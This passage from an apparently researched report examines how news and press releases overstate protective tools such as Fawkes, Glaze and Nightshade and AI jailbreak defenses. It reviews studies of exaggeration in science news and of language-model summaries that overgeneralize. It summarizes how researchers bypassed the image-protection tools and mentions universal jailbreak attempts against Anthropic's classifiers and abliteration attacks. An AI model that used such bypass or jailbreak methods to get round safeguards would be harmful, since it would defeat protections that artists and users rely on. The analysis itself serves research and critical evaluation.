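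Cloaking also came too late for many people, since a company can rely on photos they posted before the tools existed. The university's release advised users who already had many photos online to "release even more images of themselves, all cloaked". If the cloaks later fail, those users will have given facial recognition companies more photos to use. The extra harm is probably small for someone who was already recognizable, but it could be large for someone who had kept almost all their photos offline.

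### Glaze

Glaze, released in March 2023, is meant to stop people from using image generators to imitate an artist's style. Someone can imitate a living artist by further training a generator such as Stable Diffusion on about 20 of the artist's works. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Glaze* that this takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics processor. Glaze makes small changes to each artwork so that the generator learns a different style and the imitations look wrong.

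Shan and colleagues asked artists to compare original works with imitations and rate how well Glaze had protected the original style. The success rate was the share of ratings that were "successful" or "very successful". With Stable Diffusion, the rate was 94.3% for four living artists and 93.3% for historical ones, compared with less than 5% without Glaze. When an artist had cloaked only a quarter of their works with Glaze, the rate was 87.2%. It stayed above 85% against several attempts to remove or resist the changes Glaze makes to images. Artists also counted Glaze as successful when an imitation was simply of poor quality.

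Glaze's developers write in their paper that they were "under no illusion" that the tool would remain future-proof, and that they had warned users of this on the download page, on Twitter and by email. The Glaze Project site says that Glaze "is not a permanent solution against AI mimicry" and refers to the retest of Fawkes.

Headlines and opening paragraphs did not always include these warnings. The University of Chicago's *UChicago scientists develop new tool to protect artists from AI mimicry* presents Glaze as a way to keep image generators from learning an artist's style. The Tom's Hardware headline *Glaze 1.0 Modifies Art to Block AI-Generated Imitations* has no caveat, but in the article the writer says that imitations "might" lack the artist's brush strokes, and explains that the word "might" is there because there was no reliable way to test the tool for the article.

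The first reported break of Glaze came from Spawning, a group with its own approach to protecting artists, a register where they can opt out of AI training. In *We tested Glaze art cloaking*, the group said it had bypassed the tool in less than an hour. About three months after the release, Shan and colleagues wrote that they had not yet seen a successful attack. In December 2023, the developers rejected an academic break of Glaze, partly because the researchers had used automated scores instead of human judges and partly because the attack worked poorly on artists who were not famous.

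Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, designed a test that met both objections. They imitated five historical and five contemporary artists and paid online workers to compare two imitations of the same artist, one based on protected works and the other on unprotected works. The success rate is the share of judgments that favored the imitation based on protected works. It would be 50% if protection made no difference and close to zero if protection worked very well.

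In the original Glaze study, 6% of imitations of protected art succeeded and 4% of imitations of unprotected art failed. A judge comparing the two kinds would have reason to prefer the imitation of protected art only if it had succeeded or the other had failed, so judges should have preferred it at most 10% of the time. Hönig and colleagues got a rate of 30% before they tried to bypass Glaze, apparently because they used a different standard training program. With their best single bypass method, which relied on tools that already existed when Glaze came out, the median rate was about 40%. Across the three protection tools they tested, the method worked about equally well on historical and contemporary artists (42.2% and 43.5%).

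Hönig and colleagues conclude that their best methods are "on average, indistinguishable" from imitation of unprotected art. That is slightly too strong for a rate of 40%. The rate reaches 50% or more when they try four methods on each image and keep the one the judges liked best, but this compares the best of four attempts with a single imitation of unprotected art. If all four methods had a true rate of 42%, and five judges voted independently on each image, choosing the most popular of the four would raise the rate to about 64% by chance alone. A real imitator could also choose among several attempts, but could do the same with unprotected art.

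Hönig and colleagues wanted artists as judges, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose the tools' limits, so the study used ordinary viewers instead. They argue that ordinary viewers' opinions still matter because these are the people who might buy an imitation. The retests of Fawkes and Glaze are also not fully independent of each other, since Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who broke many earlier defenses for image classifiers, worked on both.

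The developers released Glaze 2.0 after the study, but Hönig and colleagues found that it did not stop their methods either. The developers then released version 2.1, which Hönig and colleagues say protects against the specific attacks in their paper. The new version could not protect artwork that artists had already treated with an older version and published.

### Nightshade and LightShed

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) designed Nightshade to damage the image generator itself, rather than to protect one artist's style, so that companies would have a reason not to train on art without permission. In one example, 50 altered pictures were highly likely to make a version of Stable Diffusion draw a cow whenever a user asked for a car.

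A small number of altered pictures can affect an image generator because its training data contains relatively few images of any one subject. In a popular training set of 600 million captioned images, only 0.04% of captions, or about 240,000, contain the word "fantasy". An attacker needs to outweigh only those images and related ones, and Nightshade makes each altered picture unusually influential.

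Nightshade's benefit to an artist is mainly indirect and depends on companies deciding that unlicensed art is not worth the risk. ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work* made the distinction clear by calling Nightshade the more "offensive" tool.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that detects and removes the changes that several protection tools, including Glaze and Nightshade, make to images. The program recognized 99.98% of Nightshade images and never flagged an unaltered one. The University of Cambridge (2025) announced that LightShed could make the images usable for training again, and TU Darmstadt said in *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) that the protection tools offer "only a false sense of protection".

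The 99.98% figure is easy to misread because detection alone does not defeat Nightshade. If a company detects the altered pictures and throws them out, it has done what the artists wanted. The artists lose only if the company can clean the pictures and train on them. Foerster and colleagues write in their abstract that LightShed cleans them "effectively", but the only figures in the abstract are for detection.

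Imitators may no longer need a special program to remove image protection. According to *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026), general-purpose image models removed it in eight case studies covering six schemes and outperformed existing specialized attacks.

### Raising the cost of imitation

The developers of Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade never claimed the tools would work forever. In the university's release, they hoped Fawkes would make facial recognition without consent "more difficult and expensive". Shan and colleagues hoped Glaze would give artists some protection while they waited for legal remedies.

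Fawkes seems to add very little to a facial recognition company's costs. A company that waits for better models pays nothing extra. One that wants to act sooner can run its usual model first and use a more resistant one only when the first result has low confidence. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built such a system, which sent fewer than 2% of ordinary photos through both models and was at least as accurate as the usual model alone. The company pays for the resistant model only once, however many people use Fawkes, so even hundreds of thousands of users do not create a large obstacle.

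The argument is better for Glaze, because many imitators are hobbyists who may not bother to look for a bypass. The 30% that Hönig and colleagues measured without any bypass attempt is well below 50%, so the tool still made many imitations worse. But Shan and colleagues needed about 7 minutes to cloak one work on an ordinary processor, or roughly three and a half hours for 30 works, and some of the changes are visible. The protection also varied widely between artists, who cannot check how well they are protected.

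### What users believed

Fawkes had more than 500,000 downloads by April 2021 and 840,000 by May 2022, so people kept downloading it after the retest appeared in June 2021. Shan and colleagues counted 740,000 downloads of Glaze by June 2023, and Chicago Innovation's *UChicago SAND Lab* later put the figure at 1.3 million. A download does not show that someone used the tool, and people who install an update may be counted twice.

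Some later coverage would not have helped users judge the risk. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026) says that Fawkes may not work against newer AI, but does not mention that researchers had broken it in 2021. It suggests that readers upload a cloaked photo and the original to a chatbot and ask whether both show the same person. This test can't show whether Fawkes protects them, because Fawkes is meant to mislead a system that has learned a face from cloaked photos, and the chatbot has learned nothing from them.

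There is much less evidence about what users believed. In the survey for the Glaze paper, more than 88% of 1,156 participants said they would like to use the tool, but this measures interest before use, not how much protection they expected. Scientific American describes an artist, Zakuga, who got "some much-needed peace of mind" from cloaking tools, and in the same paragraph reports experts' warning that the tools are not a long-term solution. Hönig et al. and Radiya-Dixit et al. both write of a "false sense of security", but their experiments tested the tools, not users' beliefs.

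Glaze could plausibly leave some artists more exposed to imitators than if they had never heard of it. In the Glaze survey, 53% of the artists who posted work online expected to post less of it or take some down because of AI imitation. Glaze may have persuaded some of them to keep posting. They might have kept posting anyway, since 55% of those who expected to cut back thought that doing so would significantly affect their careers.

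## What studies of other science news have measured

To measure how often news reports exaggerate, researchers need a sample chosen by a fixed rule, such as every press release from certain universities in one year. Most such studies concern health news. Researchers have traced exaggerations from papers to press releases to news stories, and in one trial, researchers edited the releases before journalists saw them.

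### From paper to press release to news

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 about health-related studies, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. It counted a release or story as exaggerated if the text went beyond the paper by giving readers more direct advice, making a stronger causal claim from a study that had found only a correlation, or applying a result to humans when the study had used animals, cells or simulations. It graded causal claims on a seven-level scale, on which "might increase cancer risk" ranks above "is associated with" and below "increases".

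Two later studies used nearly the same method. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 press releases from eight leading journals. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) examined 348 newer releases from the same 20 universities as the original study.

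| Press releases | Kind of exaggeration | Share of releases that exaggerated | Share of news that exaggerated when the release did | Share of news that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| | Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| | Inference to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Journals, 2011 | Advice | 23% | 46% | 25% |
| | Causal claims | 21% | 80% | 26% |
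| Universities, 2014–15 | Advice | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| | Causal claims | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| | Inference to humans | 21% | 72% | 9% |

For causal claims, the link between exaggeration in press releases and exaggeration in news stories is strong and hardly changes from study to study. In the 2014 study, Sumner and colleagues express it as an odds ratio of 20, which is easy to misread as "twenty times as likely". When the release was exaggerated, 81% of news stories were too, compared with 18% when it was not, so exaggeration was about 4.5 times as likely. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so the odds of an exaggerated story were 0.81 / 0.19 (about 4.3) in the first case and 0.18 / 0.82 (about 0.22) in the second, a ratio of about 20. For inference to humans, the odds ratio is 56 and the ratio of probabilities is about 9.

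The same figures allow a rough estimate of where exaggerated news comes from. Of the 261 stories about correlational research, 92 followed a release that exaggerated and 169 followed one that did not. At the rates in the table, about 75 of the 92 stories and about 30 of the 169 exaggerated. So in about 70% of the stories with an exaggerated causal claim, the release had already exaggerated. In the rest, the exaggeration came from the journalist or another source, such as an interview.

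The replication did not reproduce the result for advice. News stories were slightly less likely to contain exaggerated advice when the press release did, although the difference could be due to chance. Bratton and colleagues suspect that the definition of exaggerated advice explains this. If a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a reporter added a warning not to eat too much of it, the coders had to count the warning as exaggerated advice.

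The share of relevant university releases that made inferences to humans fell from 36% to 21%. In the meantime, most of the universities had signed an agreement to be open about animal research. Some press officers and researchers had told the team that they avoided mentioning animals so as not to draw attention to their laboratories. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that a shared rule can reduce a particular kind of overstatement.

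Exaggeration also varies widely by outlet and topic. Patro, Baruah and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing the spread of exaggerated news content over social media*, reanalyzed the 2011 university data and found that some news outlets exaggerated in about 60% of their health stories, while others seldom did. Lifestyle and childhood were among the most exaggerated topics. The data cover 668 stories from 21 outlets, so some outlets' rates must be based on few stories, but an overall average would still describe few outlets well.

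### Exaggeration that starts in the abstract

The three studies in the table measure accuracy against the paper, so a press release that repeats an abstract's overstated results counts as accurate. In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) avoided this problem by checking the abstracts too. They examined 70 press releases about randomized medical trials from EurekAlert! for "spin", meaning any reporting, deliberate or not, that emphasized the benefit of the treatment. A typical example was leaving out that the main result was not statistically significant.

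Spin appeared in the conclusions of 28 of the 70 abstracts (40%) and in 33 of the 70 press releases (47%). Of the 28 releases whose abstracts had spin, 26 had it too, compared with 7 of the 42 whose abstracts had none. Press officers' releases had spin about as often (48%) as other releases (47%).

The team also tested whether spin changes what a reader concludes. For each treatment, one pair of assessors read the full paper and a different pair read only the release. Those who read the papers judged 54% of the treatments beneficial, compared with 79% for those who read the releases. Release readers overestimated the benefit in 48% of cases when the release had spin and 8% when it didn't. The assessors were researchers, so these figures don't show how the public would react. Identifying spin also takes some judgment, and the two people who coded each document agreed only moderately.

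The abstract about abliteration attacks, which left out the success rate without a defense, misled a reporter in the same way.

The measured rate of exaggeration in science news depends heavily on what researchers count, and it ranges from 9% to 88% across these studies, so no single figure can be taken as the natural rate. In *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention Highlighted in Google Health News*, Haneef, Lazarus and colleagues (2015) found at least one kind of spin in 88% of 130 news items, using a broad list that included misleading reporting, interpretation and extrapolation. They did not determine whether the spin came from the papers or the journalists.

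### A trial that edited the releases

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested whether press releases cause exaggeration in the news with a randomized trial of 312 releases from nine British press offices, which led to 2,257 news stories. A correlation between releases and news doesn't prove that they do, because a dramatic topic might tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate, or a scientist might make the same bold claim to both.

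The researchers randomly assigned each press release to one of four groups just before it went out. For the first group, they suggested changes to the headline and main claim to match the strength of the evidence, with "may" or "is linked to" for correlations and direct causal language for experiments. For the second, they suggested adding a sentence saying whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions, and the control group got only a harmless wording change, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press office could accept, edit or reject any suggestion.

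There are two ways to analyze the results. One compares the groups as randomized, whether or not the press offices followed the suggestions. This supports conclusions about cause, but rejected suggestions dilute the measured effect. The other compares the releases by the wording journalists saw, but then other differences between the releases could explain the result, as in any correlational study.

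| Share of news stories with | Randomized groups: suggestion made / not made | Wording as issued: present in release / absent |
|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
| A main claim that matched the evidence | 62% / 60% | 67% / 39% |
| A statement about cause and effect | 15% / 10% | 20% / under 1% |

Of the three randomized differences, only the one for headlines was statistically significant, and it came mostly from the group that received both suggestions. The results were weak mainly because many press offices were already writing carefully, so the trial compared two sets of releases that were nearly the same. The main claim matched the evidence in 82% of releases when the researchers offered no suggestion and in 91% when they offered one.

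The trial's small effects are close to what a rough calculation predicts. Stories were 28 percentage points more likely to have a well-matched main claim when the release had one (67% against 39%). If the release caused that whole difference, a 9-point improvement in the releases should improve the news by 0.09 × 28, or about 2.5 points, and the trial found 2. Statements about cause and effect appeared in 40% of releases with a suggestion and 17% without. Multiplying that 23-point gap by the corresponding 20-point difference in the news gives an expected gain of about 4.6 points, and the trial found 5.

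The randomized results are therefore about what we would expect if journalists take their wording from the press release. But the results for main claims and statements about cause are also compatible with no effect. The trial makes it somewhat more likely that press releases influence the wording of news stories, but doesn't establish it.

The improvement in the press offices' own habits may be the more encouraging result. In the two years before the trial, fewer than 10% of releases about observational studies had an explicit caveat about cause. During the trial, more than 30% of the drafts had one before the researchers suggested any changes. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) also reports a fall in causal overstatement after the 2014 study appeared. Press officers may have responded to the criticism,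 but the change could also have had other causes. The offices in the trial volunteered, so they may have been unusually careful.

### Whether caution costs coverage

The evidence gives press officers and scientists little reason to fear that a caveat will make a story less attractive to journalists. Sumner and colleagues combined their university and journal releases and found that 63% of releases with a caveat about a causal claim got news coverage, compared with 47% of those without. For caveats about advice, the figures were 48% with and 56% without, a difference small enough to be chance. In the trial, Adams and colleagues found coverage for 66% of releases issued with a statement about cause and 52% of the others.

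Careful press offices may also choose better studies or have better contacts, so a correlation between caveats and coverage doesn't show that caveats attract coverage. The randomized groups, which avoid this problem, got almost equal coverage, 53% with a suggested statement and 56% without. But the groups differed by only 23 percentage points in how often the statement appeared, so this comparison was insensitive too, and a caveat could reduce the chance of coverage by more than 20 points within its margin of error. More direct evidence comes from an experiment that Bratton and colleagues describe, in which trainee journalists judged releases that differed only in the strength of the claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither seemed to affect which stories they chose, and they said they had chosen by the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience.

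The related claim that exaggeration earns no extra coverage is less secure. In the 2011 university data, exaggerated releases got coverage about 7 percentage points more often in each of the three categories, but none of the differences was significant. For causal claims in the university and journal studies combined, 57 of 95 exaggerated releases (60%) got coverage, compared with 124 of 251 others (49%). Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. The combined data show no such advantage for exaggerated advice. In a Dutch study of 129 releases, however, exaggerated ones were about 1.5 times as likely to get coverage. Exaggeration may therefore bring a modest benefit that the British studies were too small to detect.

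Adding a caveat to a press release also doesn't ensure that readers will see it. In the combined data, when a release had a caveat about a causal claim, 46% of news stories included one. In the trial, where the researchers counted only statements about whether the study could show cause, the figure was 20%. But when the release had no caveat, journalists rarely added their own.

### Summaries written by language models

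Some news sites now use language models to summarize research. The Chinese financial site that covered Cisco's tests, for instance, disclosed that an AI had written its article. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals.

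They counted a conclusion as generalized if it described a result as true of a whole category ("parental warmth is protective") instead of the people studied, used the present tense for what the study had found in the past, or recommended an action. By this standard, changing "the filter reduced successful attacks in our tests" to "the filter reduces successful attacks" would be a generalization. This small change drops the test conditions and implies that the result still holds.

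Across all models, the odds of a generalized conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the original abstracts, but the models differed widely. The table shows how often four of the newer models added a generalized conclusion when summarizing 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of the abstracts already had one, so the highest possible rate was 80%.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
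|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Most models generalized more when told not to introduce inaccuracies. Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely. Using a setting that makes a model's output less random cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%, but many chatbots don't let ordinary users change it.

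Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three models with experts who summarize clinical studies for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. This doesn't show that models do worse than journalists or press officers, who write for a different audience and may have more reason to exaggerate. The team also didn't judge whether the broader conclusions were justified, and some may have been correct even though the original paper did not state them.

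Coverage of this study had the same defects as other research coverage. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* said that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The study measured how often summaries drew broader conclusions than the original texts, and the 73% came from one model's responses to one of the three prompts. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than experts to oversimplify. The comparison with experts used only 600 of those summaries, none by Llama, and the figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities.

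The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and several generations have replaced them since. A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), compares how laypeople, scientists and newer models interpret sweeping statements such as "parental warmth is protective", but doesn't repeat the summary test. It raises the concern that models may trust such statements too readily. It also notes that DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings by citing related findings or scientific consensus, so a model's broad reading may sometimes be appropriate. The 2025 percentages are evidence that automatic summaries can remove limits from a result, but they don't show how often today's models do so.

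### Detecting exaggeration automatically

Sumner and colleagues took three to four hours to check each paper, its press release and its news coverage by hand. A program that did this reliably would make much larger studies possible. In *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, Wright and Augenstein (2021) used the British data to build a test for such programs. It contains 663 pairs of sentences, each made up of the main conclusion of an abstract and the matching sentence from the press release.

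Releases also understate claims. The release made a stronger claim than the abstract in 144 pairs (22%) and a weaker one in 113 (17%). The studies that counted only exaggeration could not detect the weaker claims. Press offices seem to change the strength of a claim often, and to strengthen it only somewhat more often than they weaken it.

The best program scored 47 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. That beat a standard method, which scored 29 with little training data, but it is far too low for checking individual articles. *RIGOURATE* (2026) takes another approach and scores a paper's claims against the paper's own evidence, which could in principle catch an overstated abstract. In *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2022), Wright argues that a program should measure how information changes between a paper and a news report, because a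 verdict of true or false misses subtle distortions.

*Hype or not?* (2025) separates hype, which consists of value judgments such as "innovative" or "promising", from exaggeration, which makes the claim itself stronger. Counting promotional words is easier than measuring exaggeration, but it only measures hype. It would miss the exaggeration in the page title saying that a security tool "Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks", which contains no promotional words.

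Hype seems to be growing in AI research. According to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026), sensational words in abstracts at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, or about one extra word in a 200-word abstract. The rise was faster than in papers from other fields, especially after AI writing assistants became widely available in late 2022. But a word count can't show whether the results justified the words, and some may have, since AI systems improved greatly over the same years.

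### Distortion in computing news

Smith and colleagues studied a field closer to AI than the health studies did. They interviewed computing researchers, who traced distortions to four sources: press releases, interviews, the incentives and formats of news outlets, and rapid copying between websites. In one case, a press release mentioned a possible app to explain why the research mattered, and international coverage described the app as a working product, although the team had only studied whether people would find it acceptable. Similarly, MSPoweruser wrote about Anthropic's classifiers as though ordinary users already had them.

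Another researcher described how an agency story that called something possible led to 20 or 30 near-copies, and later versions treated it as fact. The researchers also blamed themselves. One said that scientists tend not to tell journalists how large an effect is, so a reporter may be unable to tell that it is small. Several would accept some sensationalism if it got people to read about their work.

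In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) argues that AI hype often begins with researchers and developers. Thais says they test systems in artificial settings, treat a score on a narrow benchmark as a measure of general ability, and depend heavily on private money that rewards quick, impressive results. Thais gives examples, such as the Chinese company Baidu cheating on an image recognition benchmark, but doesn't measure how common the problem is. Several of the publicized defenses fit the pattern Thais describes.

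### How far the results apply to AI defenses

News tends to follow the wording of its source, and of the studies' findings, this is the most likely to apply to AI safety coverage. It held for universities and journals, in Britain and the Netherlands, and for caveats as well as exaggerations. A reporter who has little time to explain an unfamiliar attack on a language model probably relies on the announcement at least as much as a health reporter does. The studies' percentages are much less likely to apply.

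None of the health studies separately measured announcements by companies that, like many AI developers, had tested their own products. Yavchitz and colleagues found spin in 45% of releases about trials with commercial funding and 49% of the others, which does not support the idea that releases about commercially funded trials contain more spin. But with only 70 releases, the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 points in either direction. Paying for a drug trial is also different from writing the announcement for one's own product.

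Many AI defenses also reach the news before peer review. Sumner and colleagues compared each press release with a peer-reviewed paper, and still thought their exaggeration rates were probably too low because some papers were already exaggerated. For an AI defense, the only document to compare with the news may be the company's own report. By Sumner and colleagues' method, TechRadar's headline about stopping "almost all AI jailbreaks" would count as accurate because it matched what Anthropic had written. But AI preprints are usually free to read, so reporters can check their claims more easily than those in a paywalled medical paper.

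The kinds of exaggeration also differ. Researchers usually test an AI defense by comparing results with and without it, so confusing correlation with cause is seldom the main problem. The closest parallel is inference from animals to humans, because a fixed set of attacks stands in for real attackers much as mice stand in for patients. In both university studies, the link between press releases and news was strongest for this category. But this is only an analogy, and the health studies did not count the omissions that matter most for AI defenses, such as leaving out what the attacker knew or how many attempts were allowed.

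Finally, attackers can study a published defense and adapt to it, whereas publishing a trial of a blood pressure drug doesn't make the drug less effective. A report can therefore be accurate when it appears and misleading a week later, like the statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's public demo. Researchers who compared each story only with the original announcement would miss this. They would also have to record later tests and distinguish a reporter's exaggeration from a claim that went out of date.

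A study like this need not be very large. If a third of all announcements of AI defenses overstated their tests, a random sample of about 85 would be enough to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points. The British team needed three to four hours per set, and at that rate the coding would take about 300 hours, plus the time to follow up later tests.

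## What readers and the public believe

Even a complete count of overstated news stories would not show what readers came to believe. Adams and colleagues, for example, followed claims from press releases into news stories but did not ask readers how they understood them. Someone who reads that a defense "blocks 95%" of jailbreaks may not conclude that the chatbot is safe, or may no longer think so a month later. Even if some readers are persuaded, opinion across the whole population may not change. Psychologists have studied what readers conclude from news stories in some detail, although mostly with health news. They know less about how long such beliefs last, and polls on AI measure public opinion without showing what caused it.

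### How readers interpret strong and weak claims

In four experiments published in 2017, Adams and others asked people to rate or rank headlines by the strength of the claim. According to a British Psychological Society digest of the results, readers treated "may", "might" and "could" as equivalent, and as no stronger than a statement of correlation, although style guides treat "may" as the strongest of the three. Readers ranked a headline saying that one thing "can make" another happen much higher, just below a flat statement that it does.

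A journalist might therefore think of "can" as a hedge when most readers don't. TechRadar's headline about a system that "can stop almost all AI jailbreaks" probably sounded stronger than "may stop" would have. But the experiments concerned causes and effects, not protection from attackers. TechRadar also attributed the claim to Anthropic, which may have weakened it.

Some of the exaggeration that researchers count may make no difference to readers. According to Fradera (2017), a reanalysis of the 2014 British health data found exaggeration in only a fifth of articles when it used distinctions that readers make. Bratton and colleagues report that the link between press releases and news remained strong under this definition.

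Readers can also draw too strong a conclusion from careful wording. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, found that people took "X is associated with an increased risk of Y" to mean that X causes Y. In a randomized study quoted by the legal blog Schachtman Law, adding an explanation of a result increased the number of students in an online data analysis course who read it as causal by 15.2% (95% confidence interval 12.8% to 17.5%). News reports about defenses often explain why the defense should work, as CSIRO did with its comparison to vaccination. If the same effect occurs there, the explanation could make a weak test more convincing.

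### Whether caveats work

Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, tested whether readers notice caveats and whether caveats make stories less interesting. Participants read short news stories based on real press releases, some with a caveat at the end. They rated each story from 0 to 100 on either how confident the researchers seemed or how interesting the story was.

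| Caveat | Readers rating confidence / interest | Fall in perceived confidence | Difference in interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists want more research | 83 / 81 | 13.6 points (d = 0.90) | 0.1 points |
| The same, with a specific reason | 83 / 81 | 18.9 points (d = 1.18) | 0.4 points |
| An irrelevant fact introduced as a limitation | 99 / 99 | 6.3 points (d = 0.21) | 2.5 points |
| Original caveats in full press releases | 98 / 100 | About 5 points (d = 0.36) | 0.2 points |

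The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. None of the differences in interest was statistically significant. The scale could detect a real difference, because the topic of a story changed interest by 10 points. In another test with 99 readers, caveats did not make the stories seem harder to understand.

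The irrelevant facts lowered perceived confidence by about half as much as a general caveat, even though they placed no limit on the findings. In one story, the supposed limitation was that testosterone had also increased activity in a part of the brain involved in seeing faces. Readers were apparently responding to words such as "caveat" and "limitation" as well as to what followed them. A vague remark that a defense "isn't bulletproof" might likewise make its developers sound careful without telling readers that the test used only fixed attacks.

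Bott and colleagues measured how confident the researchers seemed to readers, not what readers believed. A reader could find Anthropic's tone cautious and still think its classifiers stop nearly every attack. The participants also had to click through the whole story before answering, so everyone saw the caveat. People who saw only the title of the Auton article about abliteration would have missed all its caveats.

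Caveats are also rare. Sumner and colleagues found one in only 14% of press releases that made causal statements about correlational research. The experiments give writers little reason to fear that caveats bore readers. Caveats also made up only about 5% of the reasons the 29 trainee journalists gave for accepting or rejecting releases that contained them. But in a study of more than 2 million social media posts about scientific findings, people shared posts that expressed more uncertainty less often.

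### Whether a first impression lasts

Participants gave their ratings immediately after reading, so the experiments don't show whether the caution lasted. Bott and colleagues review older research that gives some reason to doubt that it did. In one kind of experiment, people read that gas cylinders in a closet had caused a fire, and then that the closet had been empty. Many still mentioned the cylinders when asked about the cause.

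A caveat usually comes after the claim it limits, so readers might remember the claim and forget the caveat. But they might still remember a caveat better than a retraction, since they can accept it without rejecting the whole claim. News that a defense has been broken is closer to a retraction. Someone who read in February 2025 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers would have needed to see the update a week later, and might have kept the first impression even then.

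There is evidence that news coverage can change what people do. After reports about the side effects of statins, more patients stopped taking the drugs against medical advice. Most people who read about a chatbot's classifiers have no similar decision to make. Overstated coverage is riskier when readers can act on it directly, as they could by downloading Fawkes or Glaze.

### Experiments on AI news and safety labels

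The largest experiments on AI headlines tested headlines about AI's dangers and benefits, not about defenses. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three studies. Some saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, others saw five about its present harms, others saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none.

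In the first study, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7% of the scale's range. In the third, the increase was 0.25 on the same scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, it was 0.31, which was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that the headlines made people less worried about AI's immediate harms. Five alarming headlines in a row moved opinion only slightly, so one reassuring headline about a classifier probably moves it less, though it could have a larger effect on beliefs about that product.

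Other experiments varied warnings or labels on AI systems:

- *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a personal dilemma with a chatbot that agreed with them too readily. The two more explicit warnings reduced trust in its performance by d = 0.11 and trust in its morals by 0.16 to 0.18. A basic notice that it was an AI had no detectable effect on any of these perceptions.
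- Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" car AI. The choice of word did not change their judgments of three driving scenarios. "Trustworthy" did make the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent.
- *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) concerns mathematical checks on programs that give investment advice. It cites earlier studies in which certification labels had no effect on trust and others in which website seals increased it.

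These results suggest that a short statement about safety has little or no effect on trust. They also show why researchers should measure behavior separately from trust. The title of the sycophancy study indicates that people can trust a chatbot slightly less and still be influenced by it just as much. The subtitle of the robo-advisor study raises the opposite possibility, that verification might be irrelevant to trust "yet decisive for investment behavior".

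Who makes the claim may also matter to readers. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), some people said approval by professionals would make them trust an AI label, while others doubted they could rely on one. One interviewee wanted a central body so that companies could not each invent their own labels. If news readers feel the same way, a report that doesn't mention that a company tested its own defense leaves out information they would have used to judge the claim.

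No published experiment appears to have varied news coverage of an AI defense and measured what readers then believed about it. In a fairly simple version, researchers could show one group the headline "System blocks 95% of jailbreaks" and another group the same result with the number and type of attacks. They could then ask both groups how likely a determined attacker would be to succeed and whether participants would use the system for private data, and repeat the questions a month later.

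Two recent studies offer useful methods. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) measures people's views before and after they read about AI, to show how each person's views changed. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), which covers health questions, measures people's general trust in chatbots separately from their confidence in deciding when to rely on them. An accurate report about a defense could help readers decide when to rely on a chatbot without changing their general trust.

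To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, a study comparing two groups needs about 16/d² people in each. An effect as large as the general caveat's (0.90) requires about 20 people per group, while one as small as the warning labels' effect on trust in performance (0.11) requires about 1,300 per group, or 2,600 in total. Paying 2,600 people at the rate Bott and colleagues used in their first experiment, £1.30 each, would cost about £3,400.

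### What polls have found

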